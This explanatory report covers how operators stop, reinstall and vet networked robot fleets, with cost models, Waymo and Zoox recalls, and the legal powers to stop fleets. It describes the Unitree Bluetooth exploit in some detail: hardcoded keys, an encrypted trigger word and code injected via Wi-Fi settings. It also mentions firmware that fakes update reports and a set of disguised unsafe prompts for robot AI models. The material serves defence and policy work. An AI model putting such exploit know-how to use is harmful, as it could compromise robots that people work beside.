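# Shutting down or reinstalling a networked robot fleet until each machine is checked

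## What a connected fleet consists of, and what it means to vet a unit

A connected robot fleet is a group of machines that share software, an operator and a central service reached over a network. Warehouse robots, driverless taxis and delivery drones commonly work this way. The operator can improve every machine with one update, but one bad update, or one intruder in the central service, can also affect every machine at about the same time. The operator may then have to stop the fleet, restore its software and check each machine before returning it to work. IT departments do something similar after a virus outbreak, as do airlines when a defect turns up in an aircraft type. Stopping a robot, though, can leave a heavy object in a road or a hospital corridor, and a robot that returns to work too early can injure someone.

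The amount of checking needed depends on what each machine, or unit, contains and how much of that the units share.

### The layers of a unit

The bottom layer is the hardware, which includes the motors, sensors, battery and circuit boards. The next layer is the firmware, a set of small programs stored in the chips to run individual components such as a camera or a motor driver. Firmware runs first when the power comes on and loads the operating system, which manages memory, files and network connections. The control software runs on top of the operating system and turns a goal such as "go to bay 14" into wheel speeds and joint angles, many times a second. Many robots now also have an AI model, a trained network that interprets camera images and instructions and picks the next action.

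Much of this is ordinary computing. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) reviewed 89 studies on the security of humanoid robots in *SoK*. They point out that humanoids depend on Linux, a widely used message-passing system called ROS, and over-the-air updates, which deliver new software through the network connection. Humanoids therefore have the weaknesses of networked computers as well as those of machinery. The review divides a humanoid into seven layers. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, divide robots in general into four, with the cloud at the top, and stress that a failure rarely stays in the layer where it began.

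Both surveys divide a robot by function. Restoring a fleet also requires separating what should be identical in every unit from what should differ. The identical part is the software image, the complete, fixed copy of the software that every unit of one type should run, from firmware up to any AI model. The part that differs is the unit state, which includes calibration, settings, keys, logs, maps, memory and anything the unit has learned in use.

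Calibration shows why the difference matters. Suppose two robots leave the same production line, and one has a camera misaligned by half a degree and a calibration file that corrects for it. If a technician accidentally swaps the two robots' files, each will miss an object a metre away by about 9 millimetres, even though both are running the right software.

Checking a software image is easy in principle. A computer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes, and compares it with the hash of the approved copy. The correct unit state differs from one unit to the next, so there is no approved copy to compare it with. A technician has to judge whether the state is plausible, restore it from a backup or measure it again.

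The order of the layers matters too, because a checking program reads files through the operating system. If an attacker controls the operating system, it can return clean copies of files that the attacker has changed. Compromised firmware can give the operating system false data in the same way. A trustworthy check therefore has to start from a root of trust, which is something below all of these layers that ordinary software cannot alter, usually hardware.

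### What the units share

The central service assigns tasks, collects logs, often stores the maps and usually runs the update channel. Before a unit installs an update, it checks a digital signature that the manufacturer made with a secret signing key. A valid signature shows who released the software and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show whether the software is any good. If a thief copies the signing key, every unit in the fleet will accept the thief's software as genuine.

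Robots also send data up to the cloud. Feng and colleagues place training systems and fleet data in the same cloud layer as the update channel, along with the links between robots and shared foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks). If a fleet's recordings feed the next round of training, bad data from a few tampered units could end up in the model that the whole fleet uses.

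The shared model is the newest item on the list. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model on 10 November 2026. This type of model takes in camera images and written or spoken instructions and outputs movements. Google tested it with the robot maker Apptronik on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and laid them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, with 96% success, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). A reasoning model followed the workflow while an action model moved the arms and hands, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), so an operator would have to keep track of both models' versions.

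These models can run outside the robot. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds some delay to each command, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. The previous generation came with a smaller version for robots that have to work without a network, as *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) described in July. When the model runs on a supplier's servers, inspecting the unit's own storage can't check that part of the software image. The supplier could change the model and every hash on every robot would still match, so the operator needs the supplier to keep the model at a fixed version and confirm which version is running.

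One model can also control very different machines. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that in Google's July demonstrations, a single checkpoint (a saved version of a trained model) controlled Apollo 2 robots with two different makes of hand and a two-armed Franka Duo with a simple gripper. Different manufacturers can also share a model. Boston Dynamics (2026) announced in January that it would work with Google DeepMind to put Gemini Robotics models into its Atlas humanoid, and UA.News lists Boston Dynamics, Apptronik and Agile Robots among the partners that already have version 2.5. Access is still limited to partners, but if these trials turn into ordinary use, a defect in one supplier's model could stop the fleets of several competing companies at the same time.

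### Why a fleet stops

A shared fault is a defect in the software image or the central service, so every unit has it. Weaknesses in a shared AI model are faults of this kind. Along with its new model, Google published a set of 1,500 prompts that disguise unsafe requests to a robot as harmless ones. Its supervising model resisted 99.5% of such attempts according to Infobae and 98.8% according to UA.News. Both figures are high, but a prompt that gets past one robot will probably get past every other robot with the same model.

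Checking that each unit runs its image correctly does not show whether the image itself has a fault that all the units share. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the current image contains a dangerous defect. Technicians then check 1,000 robots, and all 1,000 hashes match. The matches rule out tampering with the image on individual units, but they were just as likely with a bad image as with a good one, so the chance of a defect is still 30%.

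Only a test of the image itself can change that number. The operator can run the test once for each type of body, rather than on every robot, because a model that works with one type of hand may fail with another. The test also has to recreate the conditions that set off the fault. If a defect appears about once in 1,000 hours of operation, a thousand working robots will run into it roughly every hour, while a single robot running day and night on a test bench would need about six weeks on average. A weekend of testing one robot without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the defect is fixed.

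A unit fault is a defect, tampering or infection that some units have and others do not, such as a worn gearbox or a corrupted map. Testing one robot reveals little about the others, so sampling works badly. If 10 robots in 1,000 carry malicious software and technicians check 100 at random, they will on average find one and leave nine in service. About one time in three, they will find none. Clearing the fleet therefore requires checking every unit that could have the fault.

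Real incidents can combine the two. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four robot models from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, two four-legged and two humanoid. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes how it worked. The robots accept Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth, and they protected these with encryption keys that Unitree had written into the software. Makris had already published the keys in July. The robots treated anyone who used them to encrypt the word "unitree" as an authorised user. An attacker could then enter program code in place of the network name and password, and the robot would run it with full control of the operating system.

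Every robot with that software had the flaw, which made it a shared fault. An infection through the flaw would start as a unit fault, but one infected robot could pass it to others within Bluetooth range. An operator would need to install a corrected image on all the robots and inspect each one for signs of intrusion. Wiping the infected robots and reinstalling the old image would leave them as open to attack as before. Makris also warned that an attacker could plant code in the start-up routine that blocks new firmware without the owner's knowledge. A robot's report that it has installed the update is therefore poor evidence that it has.

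The central service can also go down because of a power cut, a network failure or a supplier's outage. A robot whose model runs in the cloud then cannot choose its next action, even if the robot and its software are working properly. If the outage was not malicious, vetting is lighter. The operator checks the service once after it comes back, then checks each unit for effects of the interruption, such as a half-finished task, an out-of-date map or a missed update. If an intruder brought the service down, the signing keys and the update channel are suspect as well, and the operator should treat the event as a shared fault until an investigation shows otherwise.

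### Four questions for each unit

Vetting means checking a unit against stated criteria before it may work again. The criteria come down to four questions.

1. Is this the right machine?
2. Does it run the approved image?
3. Is its state sound?
4. Does it behave correctly?

Vetting starts with confirming the unit's identity, so that every later result goes into the right record. A unit can prove its identity with a unique secret key locked in its hardware. Keys that are the same in every robot, like those in the Unitree machines, can't be used to distinguish one robot from another, or from an outsider who has read the keys online.

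A technician can check on the spot whether a unit is running the approved software image by comparing hashes, or a distant computer can check through remote attestation, a protocol by which the unit proves which software it is running. "Approved" should mean that somebody has tested the image against the fault that stopped the fleet. If it means only that the manufacturer signed the image, a defective image will pass on every unit.

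Checking a unit's state takes more judgement. The technician looks for calibration that no longer fits the hardware, user accounts that nobody recognises, and maps or learned behaviour acquired while the unit was faulty. A backup helps only if it dates from before the trouble began, and the operator may not know when that was.

To check behaviour, the operator has the unit do its real work in a place where mistakes are harmless. The pass mark has to allow for some errors, because healthy robots make mistakes too. If, for simplicity, the 96% from the Mercedes-Benz trial is applied to each pick separately, a healthy robot has about a 13% chance (0.96 to the power of 50) of completing 50 picks without an error. Requiring a perfect run would therefore reject about seven in eight healthy robots. The operator has to know the normal error rate and look for units that do clearly worse. The other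 checks are still needed after a good result, because malicious code can stay inactive during the test and act a week later.

Some makes of robot can probably prove much more of this than others without hands-on work. Surve and colleagues scored the security of three humanoids on sale, and the results ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%.

### The example fleet

This report uses an invented fleet of 1,000 robots, called the example fleet, to illustrate costs and delays. It has 800 warehouse robots, 180 robots that carry deliveries around hospitals and 20 that assist people who cannot do without them. The fleet's size is realistic. The logistics company GXO plans to bring up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids into its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

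| Quantity (all figures invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Warehouse robots | 800 |
| Hospital delivery robots | 180 |
| Robots attending people who depend on them | 20 |
| Value of one robot's service | $400 a day |
| Work to reinstall and check one unit | 2 technician-hours |
| Technicians | 25 |
| Units completed | 100 a day |

The last figure follows from the two above it if each technician works eight hours a day, since 25 technicians then supply 200 hours, enough for 100 robots. At that rate the whole fleet takes ten working days, but this covers only the work on individual units. Three types of robot mean three software images, and somebody has to find the fault and test each corrected image before any technician can usefully start.

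The flat $400 per robot per day is a simplification, and it fits the 20 attending robots worst. At that rate they account for $8,000 of the $400,000 the fleet earns in a day, a figure that reflects very little of what happens to a person whose robot stops.

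## Deciding how much of the fleet to stop, and what it costs

An operator that learns of a fault can usually forbid one function, close an area, stop one software version, take units out of service in batches or stop everything. Wider stops usually cost more, but narrower ones need better evidence, because the operator has to know which units and situations the fault doesn't affect.

### From one forbidden function to a full stop

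Forbidding a function makes sense when the fault appears only during one activity, such as driving on freeways or lifting from high shelves. The ban also has to rely on a part of the system that still works. Suppose a driverless car sometimes fails to recognise roadworks. Telling it to avoid roadworks achieves little, because it would have to recognise them first. Banning it from freeways works much better, because the fault doesn't affect the map that shows where the freeways are.

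Closing an area makes sense when a fault has a local trigger, such as a flood, a wrong map or interference on one hospital's radio network. Incidents that cluster in one place are a reason to look for such a trigger, but the operator should be able to say what it is. If they can't, the fault may be a general one that showed up there first.

To justify stopping one software version, the operator has to compare robots that have it with robots that don't. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 robots in the example fleet have a new version, and the first three failures all happen among those 100. If the version made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The operator can reasonably stop the 100 and leave the other 900 working, once it has checked that the 100 have nothing else in common, such as a single warehouse. Aviation regulators did something similar in November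 2025, when they ordered airlines to correct a software fault in certain Airbus A320-family aircraft before flying them again.

In a batch stop, technicians service some units while the rest keep working. This suits a fault that is uncommon among units, does limited harm and can't spread. Stopping the whole fleet is the right choice if an intruder may control the central service or hold the signing key, if units can infect one another, or if the units share a dangerous fault with no known trigger.

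### The break-even rule

A simple rule helps with all of these choices. The operator should stop a unit when

p × h > v + w

Here p is the chance that the unit is faulty, and h is the expected harm per day if it is. For example, a faulty robot with a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of causing a $10 million accident has an h of $10,000. On the other side, v is the value of a day's service, and w is the harm from withdrawing it.

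In the example fleet, v is $400. If w is zero and h is $10,000, the operator should stop any robot with more than a 4% chance of being faulty. For a robot that keeps somebody alive, w can outweigh everything else in the rule.

The operator collects most of v, while patients, pedestrians and road workers bear much of h. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to stop its robots too late.

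### Ten days of checking

Reinstalling and checking the example fleet takes ten days under either plan. If the operator stops all 1,000 robots at once and releases 100 at the end of each day, it loses 1,000 robot-days of service on the first day, 900 on the second and so on, for a total of 5,500. If the operator stops only the batch that technicians are working on, each robot loses one day of service, but 900 unchecked robots work on the first day, 800 on the second and so on, for a total of 4,500 robot-days.

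| | Stop all, release 100 a day | Stop only each day's batch |
|---|---|---|
| Service lost | 5,500 robot-days | 1,000 robot-days |
| Cost of lost service | $2.2 million | $0.4 million |
| Unchecked running | none | 4,500 robot-days |
| Total cost with expected harm, p = 2% | $2.2 million | $1.3 million |
| Total cost with expected harm, p = 5% | $2.2 million | $2.65 million |

Working in batches saves $1.8 million of service but adds 4,500 unchecked robot-days, so the two plans break even when expected harm is $400 per unchecked robot-day. If h is $10,000, the operator should keep the fleet running when the chance of a fault is 2%, because expected harm is then $200 per robot-day, and stop the fleet when the chance is 5%, which raises expected harm to $500.

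These totals are averages, and the same 5% can describe two different risks. If the fault is a unit fault, about 50 robots have it and the batch plan will result in close to $2.25 million of harm. If it is a shared fault, there is a 95% chance that no robot has it and a 5% chance that all of them do. If all of them do, 900 faulty robots would cause about $9 million of harm on the first day alone. An operator that couldn't survive that loss should stop at a lower p than the rule gives.

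The operator can also apply the rule to each group of robots separately. Suppose p is 5%, a faulty hospital delivery robot does $30,000 of expected harm a day because it works among patients, and a faulty warehouse robot does $2,000 because it works behind a fence. The expected harm is $1,500 a day for each hospital robot and $100 for each warehouse robot. The operator should stop all 180 hospital robots, service them first and take the warehouse robots in batches. Eighty of the hospital robots have to wait until the second day for service. Keeping those 80 stopped on the first day costs $32,000 and avoids $120,000 of expected harm.

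Hiring more technicians makes a full stop much cheaper but doesn't change the $400 threshold. With 50 technicians instead of 25, the work takes five days and a full stop loses 3,000 robot-days, or $1.2 million. The work still takes 2,000 technician-hours in total, so the operator could spend up to $1 million on overtime and agency fees and still save money.

### When one unit can corrupt others

The rule so far treats each robot's harm as its own. If a faulty robot can infect others, the operator has to add the cost of that:

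p × (h + r × c) > v + w

The new terms are r, the number of other units that a faulty one corrupts per day, and c, the cost of each corrupted unit. Suppose an infected robot infects another every two days, so r is 0.5, and each newly infected robot works for three days before anyone notices, so c is $30,000. Spread then adds $15,000 a day to the original $10,000, and the threshold for stopping falls from 4% to 1.6%.

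Even this estimate is too low, because newly infected robots infect others in turn. At the same rate, the number of infected robots grows by half each day, so one becomes about 58 in ten days if nobody intervenes.

Spread also undermines the batch plan. A robot cleaned on Monday returns to work among 900 unchecked ones and may be infected again by Tuesday, unless the new image fixes the vulnerability that let the infection in. Cutting communication between robots can lower r without stopping any of them, but the operator has to know every route the infection could take. An infection that travels by Bluetooth, as one could among the Unitree robots, would keep spreading after the central network was shut off.

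### What p is in the first hours

In the first hours the operator may have almost no idea what p is. Suppose one robot in the example fleet drives into a shelf, and its log contains commands that nobody recognises. That is one robot in 1,000, or 0.1%, but all the others may carry the same code and not have acted on it yet, so p could reasonably be anywhere from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

For a unit fault, inspecting robots at random narrows this range. If technicians inspect ten and find no infection, up to about 26% of the fleet could still be infected, at 95% confidence. Bringing that upper limit below the 4% threshold requires inspecting about 75 robots and finding them all clean, which would take 25 technicians six hours. If one of the 75 is infected, the upper limit is about 6%, and the operator still can't tell whether the infected share of the fleet is above or below the threshold. These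 figures hold only if inspections never miss an infection.

Those six hours can be worth a lot. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a fifth of the fleet is infected and a 90% chance that only 0.1% is. The expected infection rate is about 2.1%, so by the rule the fleet should keep running. Ten days of batches would then cost about $1.3 million on average if the operator never changed its plan. But the first batch of 75 robots is also a sample of the fleet. If a fifth of the fleet were infected, technicians would expect to find 15 infected robots in that batch, and the operator could stop the rest of the fleet that afternoon. This option lowers the average cost to about $0.7 million.

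Waiting while the fleet runs is cheap here only because the expected harm is low. If p is 10% and the robots work round the clock, each hour of running does about $42,000 of expected harm, while each hour of a full stop loses about $17,000 of service. In that case, the operator should stop the fleet first and investigate afterwards. A six-hour pause costs $100,000, and if the investigation clears the fleet, the robots can be back at work the same day.

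With a shared fault, inspecting robots doesn't help, and engineers may need weeks to find the cause.

### Waymo's stops in 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used several of these options in 2026. Its recalls were less drastic than they sound. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that a vehicle has a safety defect, along with a plan to correct it. Waymo owns all of its cars and can change their software remotely, so it can recall the entire fleet without taking any cars off the road.

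On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water, slowed down and carried on. That same day Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall followed on 6 May and covered 3,791 vehicles. One incident was enough to recall them all because they had the same driving system. Waymo called the restriction an interim remedy, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing the final one. Waymo does not appear to have published a final remedy.

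Despite the restriction, several cars ran into floodwater in Atlanta in May and one had to be recovered, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo then paused its whole Atlanta service. After flash floods, it also paused operations in other Southern states, including Texas and Tennessee, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* reported. In the terms used above, Waymo had moved from forbidding a function to closing areas.

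The freeway restrictions widened in the same way. In one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them, according to the filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Then on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had failed to recognise the roadworks or had prioritised avoiding another hazard. The next day Waymo imposed a new restriction on freeway driving until it had found and dealt with the root causes, but kept its cars running on surface streets.

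In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles over these 13 incidents and others that it did not itemise. This time it had a full remedy, new software that recognises freeway roadworks better, gives them priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that gets into one. It began installing the update on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Riders in Phoenix got freeway trips back on 29 July, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

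The remedy did not prevent further incidents. Waymo cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

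California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. The DMV dated its three-car incident to 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, but Rivers gives 9 November for the three cars in the recall documents. If these are the same incident and the DMV's date is right, it happened before the 6 November update and is no evidence that the update failed. The DMV's broader complaint, which doesn't depend on the date, was that the November incidents came after Waymo had made corrections for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

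Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and Waymo had already finished updating their software on 6 November. The other involved closed freeway lanes, and as of 30 November Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

Something similar may have happened with school buses. In November 2025, Waymo finished updating its fleet to stop cars from passing school buses with their red lights flashing. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents came after it. An operator that sets p to zero once it installs an update will therefore restart too confidently.

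### Would a wider stop have been justified?

We can roughly test the break-even rule on the autumn incidents. The fleet of 4,488 cars had eight incidents in 37 days, or about one per 21,000 vehicle-days. All the cars share the driving system, so p is close to 1 and the decision depends on h. We assume that a robotaxi's day of service is worth $400, as in the example fleet, and that freeway trips account for a tenth of that.

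A full stop would then have been worth its cost only if the average incident did more than $8.3 million of harm, and a freeway ban only if it did more than $830,000. If one incident in ten killed a road worker, and the people deciding valued a life at $10 million, the average harm would be $1 million, which would justify the freeway ban but not a full stop.

The DMV had to decide without knowing what share of incidents would be fatal, and nobody knows whether one in ten is close. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November, which is reassuring but weak evidence. If one incident in ten were fatal, there would still be a 31% chance of seeing no deaths in 11 incidents. If the true figure is one in 100, the freeway ban does more harm than good on these assumptions.

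Narrow stops are also better because engineers need time to find a cause. Waymo first installed its remedy four weeks after its 19 May restriction. If the example fleet stood still for four weeks, it would lose $11.2 million before technicians had reinstalled any robots, five times the cost of the ten-day stop. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo offered freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, so its freeway pauses were far cheaper than a full stop would have been.

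### Zoox's two recalls

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has handled one incident with a narrow restriction and another with a full stop. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into an active fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not yet marked off with cones. It braked hard and tried to steer away, then stopped and reversed out with a remote worker's guidance. Zoox reviewed its records and found no similar events. It strengthened its measures for keeping vehicles away from fires while it wrote a software update, and recalled all 105 of its robotaxis on 8 July, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox released the update to all 105 in the week of 17 July, according to TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

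Zoox had been much more cautious a year earlier. On 8 May 2025 an electric scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox paused all driverless driving that day. It found the cause, tested a correction in simulation and on vehicles, installed it throughout the fleet and resumed on 21 May, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025).

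Zoox did not say in its filings why the two decisions differed, but the break-even rule fits both. Fires are rare, and a dispatcher can route vehicles around those reported by emergency services. A person can fall next to a stopped car on any street, so Zoox could not avoid the risk by excluding a function or area. A car that drives over someone may kill them. The 2025 robotaxis were still test vehicles, so a day without them cost Zoox relatively little.

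The narrow response in 2026 did carry a risk that Zoox could not judge from its own records alone, because one event in a fleet of 105 can look isolated even when similar events are happening in other companies' fleets. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the week before Zoox announced the recall, the top US auto safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency workers.

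### The harm of withdrawing a safer machine

The calculations so far have left out w. The usual argument for including it is that robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, so stopping them puts passengers into more dangerous cars. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers cites. Some riders did switch to services such as Uber during the summer freeway pause, judging by the social media comments in Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*.

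A rough calculation shows how large w might be. Waymo provides about 500,000 trips a week. Suppose the average trip is five miles, human drivers have one serious crash every 5 million miles, and each serious crash does $5 million of harm. If Waymo stopped completely and every passenger took a human-driven car instead, there would be about one extra serious crash every two weeks. Spread over 4,488 vehicles, that makes w about $75 per vehicle per day. Adding this to a v of $400 would raise the threshold for stopping from 4% to 4.75% when h is $10,000, which would rarely change the decision.

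Independent evidence supports Waymo's general claim but shows a smaller advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% lower than that of human drivers, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. The institute's researchers cautioned that the comparison is difficult because people and companies report crashes under different rules. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since the institute's is for crashes in general and Waymo's is for serious ones. Using 76% in the calculation lowers w to about $60.

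The crash rate per mile is the figure that matters for w, because passengers who switch will travel roughly the same distance in another car. Raw crash counts can mislead because they also rise when a fleet grows. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company was also adding cars, and the crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

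The assumption most likely to be wrong is that every passenger switches to a human-driven car. Some would take a train or stay at home, which makes w smaller. A partial stop reduces w further because most of the service continues. But if it keeps robotaxis off freeways, they may have to take different and longer routes, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out. Each extra mile on city streets adds some risk.

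The argument also has a weakness that better crash data can't fix. A safety record is an average over the conditions the cars have met so far, but a fault matters because it makes the cars do worse than average in a particular condition. A fleet can be far safer than human drivers overall and still be more dangerous than they are beside a lane full of road workers. Banning the cars from that one situation keeps nearly all of the safety benefit. After an intrusion, the record is no help because the cars may no longer be running the same software.

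Nobody appears to have measured whether crashes rose during Waymo's pauses, and an increase would be hard to detect. The summer pause lasted about ten weeks for riders. On the assumptions above, even a full stop of that length would have added only about five serious crashes, too few to distinguish from the normal variation in crashes across 13 service areas.

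## Who may order a stop, and who may lift it

Waymo chose its own freeway restrictions until 11 November 2026, when California's DMV imposed one. From that day, Waymo needed the DMV's agreement to return its cars to the state's freeways, even if it had fully corrected the problem. Different organisations often hold the powers to stop and restart a fleet, and an operator should find out who holds each power before anything goes wrong.

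### Four powers

Someone must be able to send a command that the machines obey. A public authority may have the legal power to order a stop, but it usually relies on someone else to send the command. Only the holder of the signing key can supply software that the machines will accept. Someone must also decide that the fleet may go back to work.

| Power | Waymo's robotaxis in California | A US warehouse fleet of purchased robots |
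|---|---|---|
| Command the machines | Waymo | The operator, and often the manufacturer through its central service |
| Order a stop by law | The DMV and other regulators | Usually a court, at a safety agency's request |
| Supply and sign the software | Waymo | The manufacturer, with a separate supplier for the AI model |
| Approve the return | The DMV, if it ordered the stop | The operator, unless a court or regulator is involved |

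In the warehouse, inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, can't shut down a dangerous machine themselves. If the employer refuses to act, the agency has to ask a federal court for an order. Some states give their own inspectors more power, but for most of the example fleet, only the operator could order a stop within minutes.

A single objection can be enough to stop a robotaxi fleet, but restarting it may require several approvals. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the DMV's new rules leave the state utilities commission's own requirements for robotaxi companies unchanged. If three organisations each independently have a 90% chance of answering within a week, the chance that all three do is 73%. The operator should therefore agree in advance with each organisation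 on the evidence it will want, and send it to all of them at the same time.

### When the parties disagree or don't answer

Suppose the example fleet's operator bought its robots from one manufacturer and the AI model comes from another company. If the operator wants to stop the robots and the manufacturer thinks they are safe, the operator can stop them anyway, and the argument will be about who pays the $400 per robot per day.

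Deciding who may order a stop is harder if the manufacturer wants one and the operator refuses. A manufacturer with remote access can disable the robots anyway, but it may not know that 20 of the robots are attending people who depend on them. The contract should list those robots and require a phone call before anyone stops them. A manufacturer without remote access can only warn the operator and tell the authorities.

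The two companies may also agree on the facts but disagree about the probability of a fault. If the break-even threshold for stopping is 4%, an operator that puts the chance of a fault at 2% would keep the fleet running, while a manufacturer that puts it at 6% would stop it. One solution is to let the more worried company impose a 24-hour stop, and require evidence for anything longer. This costs at most $400,000 in lost service and partly offsets the operator's tendency to stop too late.

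The model supplier can stop the fleet without meaning to, by withdrawing a model that runs on its servers. The operator can continue using the old version only if its contract requires the supplier to keep running it.

The worst case is a manufacturer that doesn't answer. The researchers who found the Unitree flaw said the company had stopped replying to them. The operator can keep its robots stopped or forbid the affected function, but it can't install its own fix if the robots accept only software signed by the manufacturer. A contract can provide for this by placing a copy of the signing key and the source code with a third party, which releases them if the manufacturer fails or stops responding. However, storing the key in a second place gives thieves another opportunity to steal it.

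An operator that makes its own repairs may also take on new legal duties. HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communications equipment, says that under the EU's machinery rules, a user that integrates a new type of machine and creates new or greater hazards can legally become the manufacturer of the whole system. It recommends asking an independent expert before changing an existing system.

### Recalls, directives and suspensions

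Four legal instruments show how differently the law can deal with a dangerous machine.

| Instrument | Trigger | Whom it binds | What ends it | Use in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recall | The manufacturer or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect | The manufacturer, which must notify owners and offer a free remedy | The remedy, vehicle by vehicle | Usually continues |
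| Emergency airworthiness directive | An aviation regulator finds an unsafe condition that needs urgent action | Everyone who operates the affected aircraft | The required work, aircraft by aircraft | Only as the directive permits |
| California permit suspension | The DMV finds an imminent hazard or another listed ground | The manufacturer that holds the permit | The DMV's decision that the manufacturer has dealt with the problem | Affected cars may not drive themselves |
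| US medical device recall | The manufacturer decides to correct or remove a device, or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) orders it to | Mainly the manufacturer | The FDA's decision that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts | Often continues |

Recalled vehicles stay in use mainly because a recall binds the manufacturer rather than the owner. The manufacturer must report a defect within five working days of deciding that one exists, but designing a remedy may take months. Even once there is a remedy, federal law doesn't require a private owner to bring the car in. Dealers, however, may not sell new cars with an open recall, and larger rental companies may not rent out recalled cars.

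An airworthiness directive binds whoever operates the aircraft, so an airline that ignores it is flying illegally. The November 2025 order on the Airbus A320 family was one such directive. Directives commonly allow a flight without passengers to a place where mechanics can do the required work. A robot fleet needs a similar exception, because some units will have to move before anyone can repair them.

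Medical device law explicitly accounts for the harm of withdrawing a machine, the w in the break-even rule. When the FDA orders a recall, it cannot take devices from individual patients. It also cannot take them from a hospital if it finds that removal would be riskier than continued use, unless the hospital can replace them immediately. Many recalls are therefore corrections or warnings, and patients may keep using the device, as some did after Philips recalled its ventilators in 2021.

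No US regulator has an equivalent, for robots in general, of the airworthiness directive. An operator that wants one has to write it into its own contracts and procedures.

### California's 2026 rules

California comes closest, though only for driverless vehicles. The DMV adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, and some provisions took effect later. The rules may not last in this form. Covington reports that the Teamsters union has promised a legal challenge and that state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

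Under the rules in California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can restrict a company without suspending it. It can cut the number of cars, exclude areas, road types or weather conditions, shorten operating hours, or require a person on board. November's freeway ban is a restriction by road type.

The California DMV must normally give 30 days' notice before it suspends or revokes a permit. It can act immediately on certain grounds, including an imminent hazard and misrepresentation of safety information. It cited misrepresentation, among other grounds, when it suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits in October 2023, after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service in the state.

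A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate order, and the DMV then has up to 21 days to hold the hearing. The order stays in force throughout. At the example fleet's rate of $400,000 a day, a 26-day wait would cost $10.4 million.

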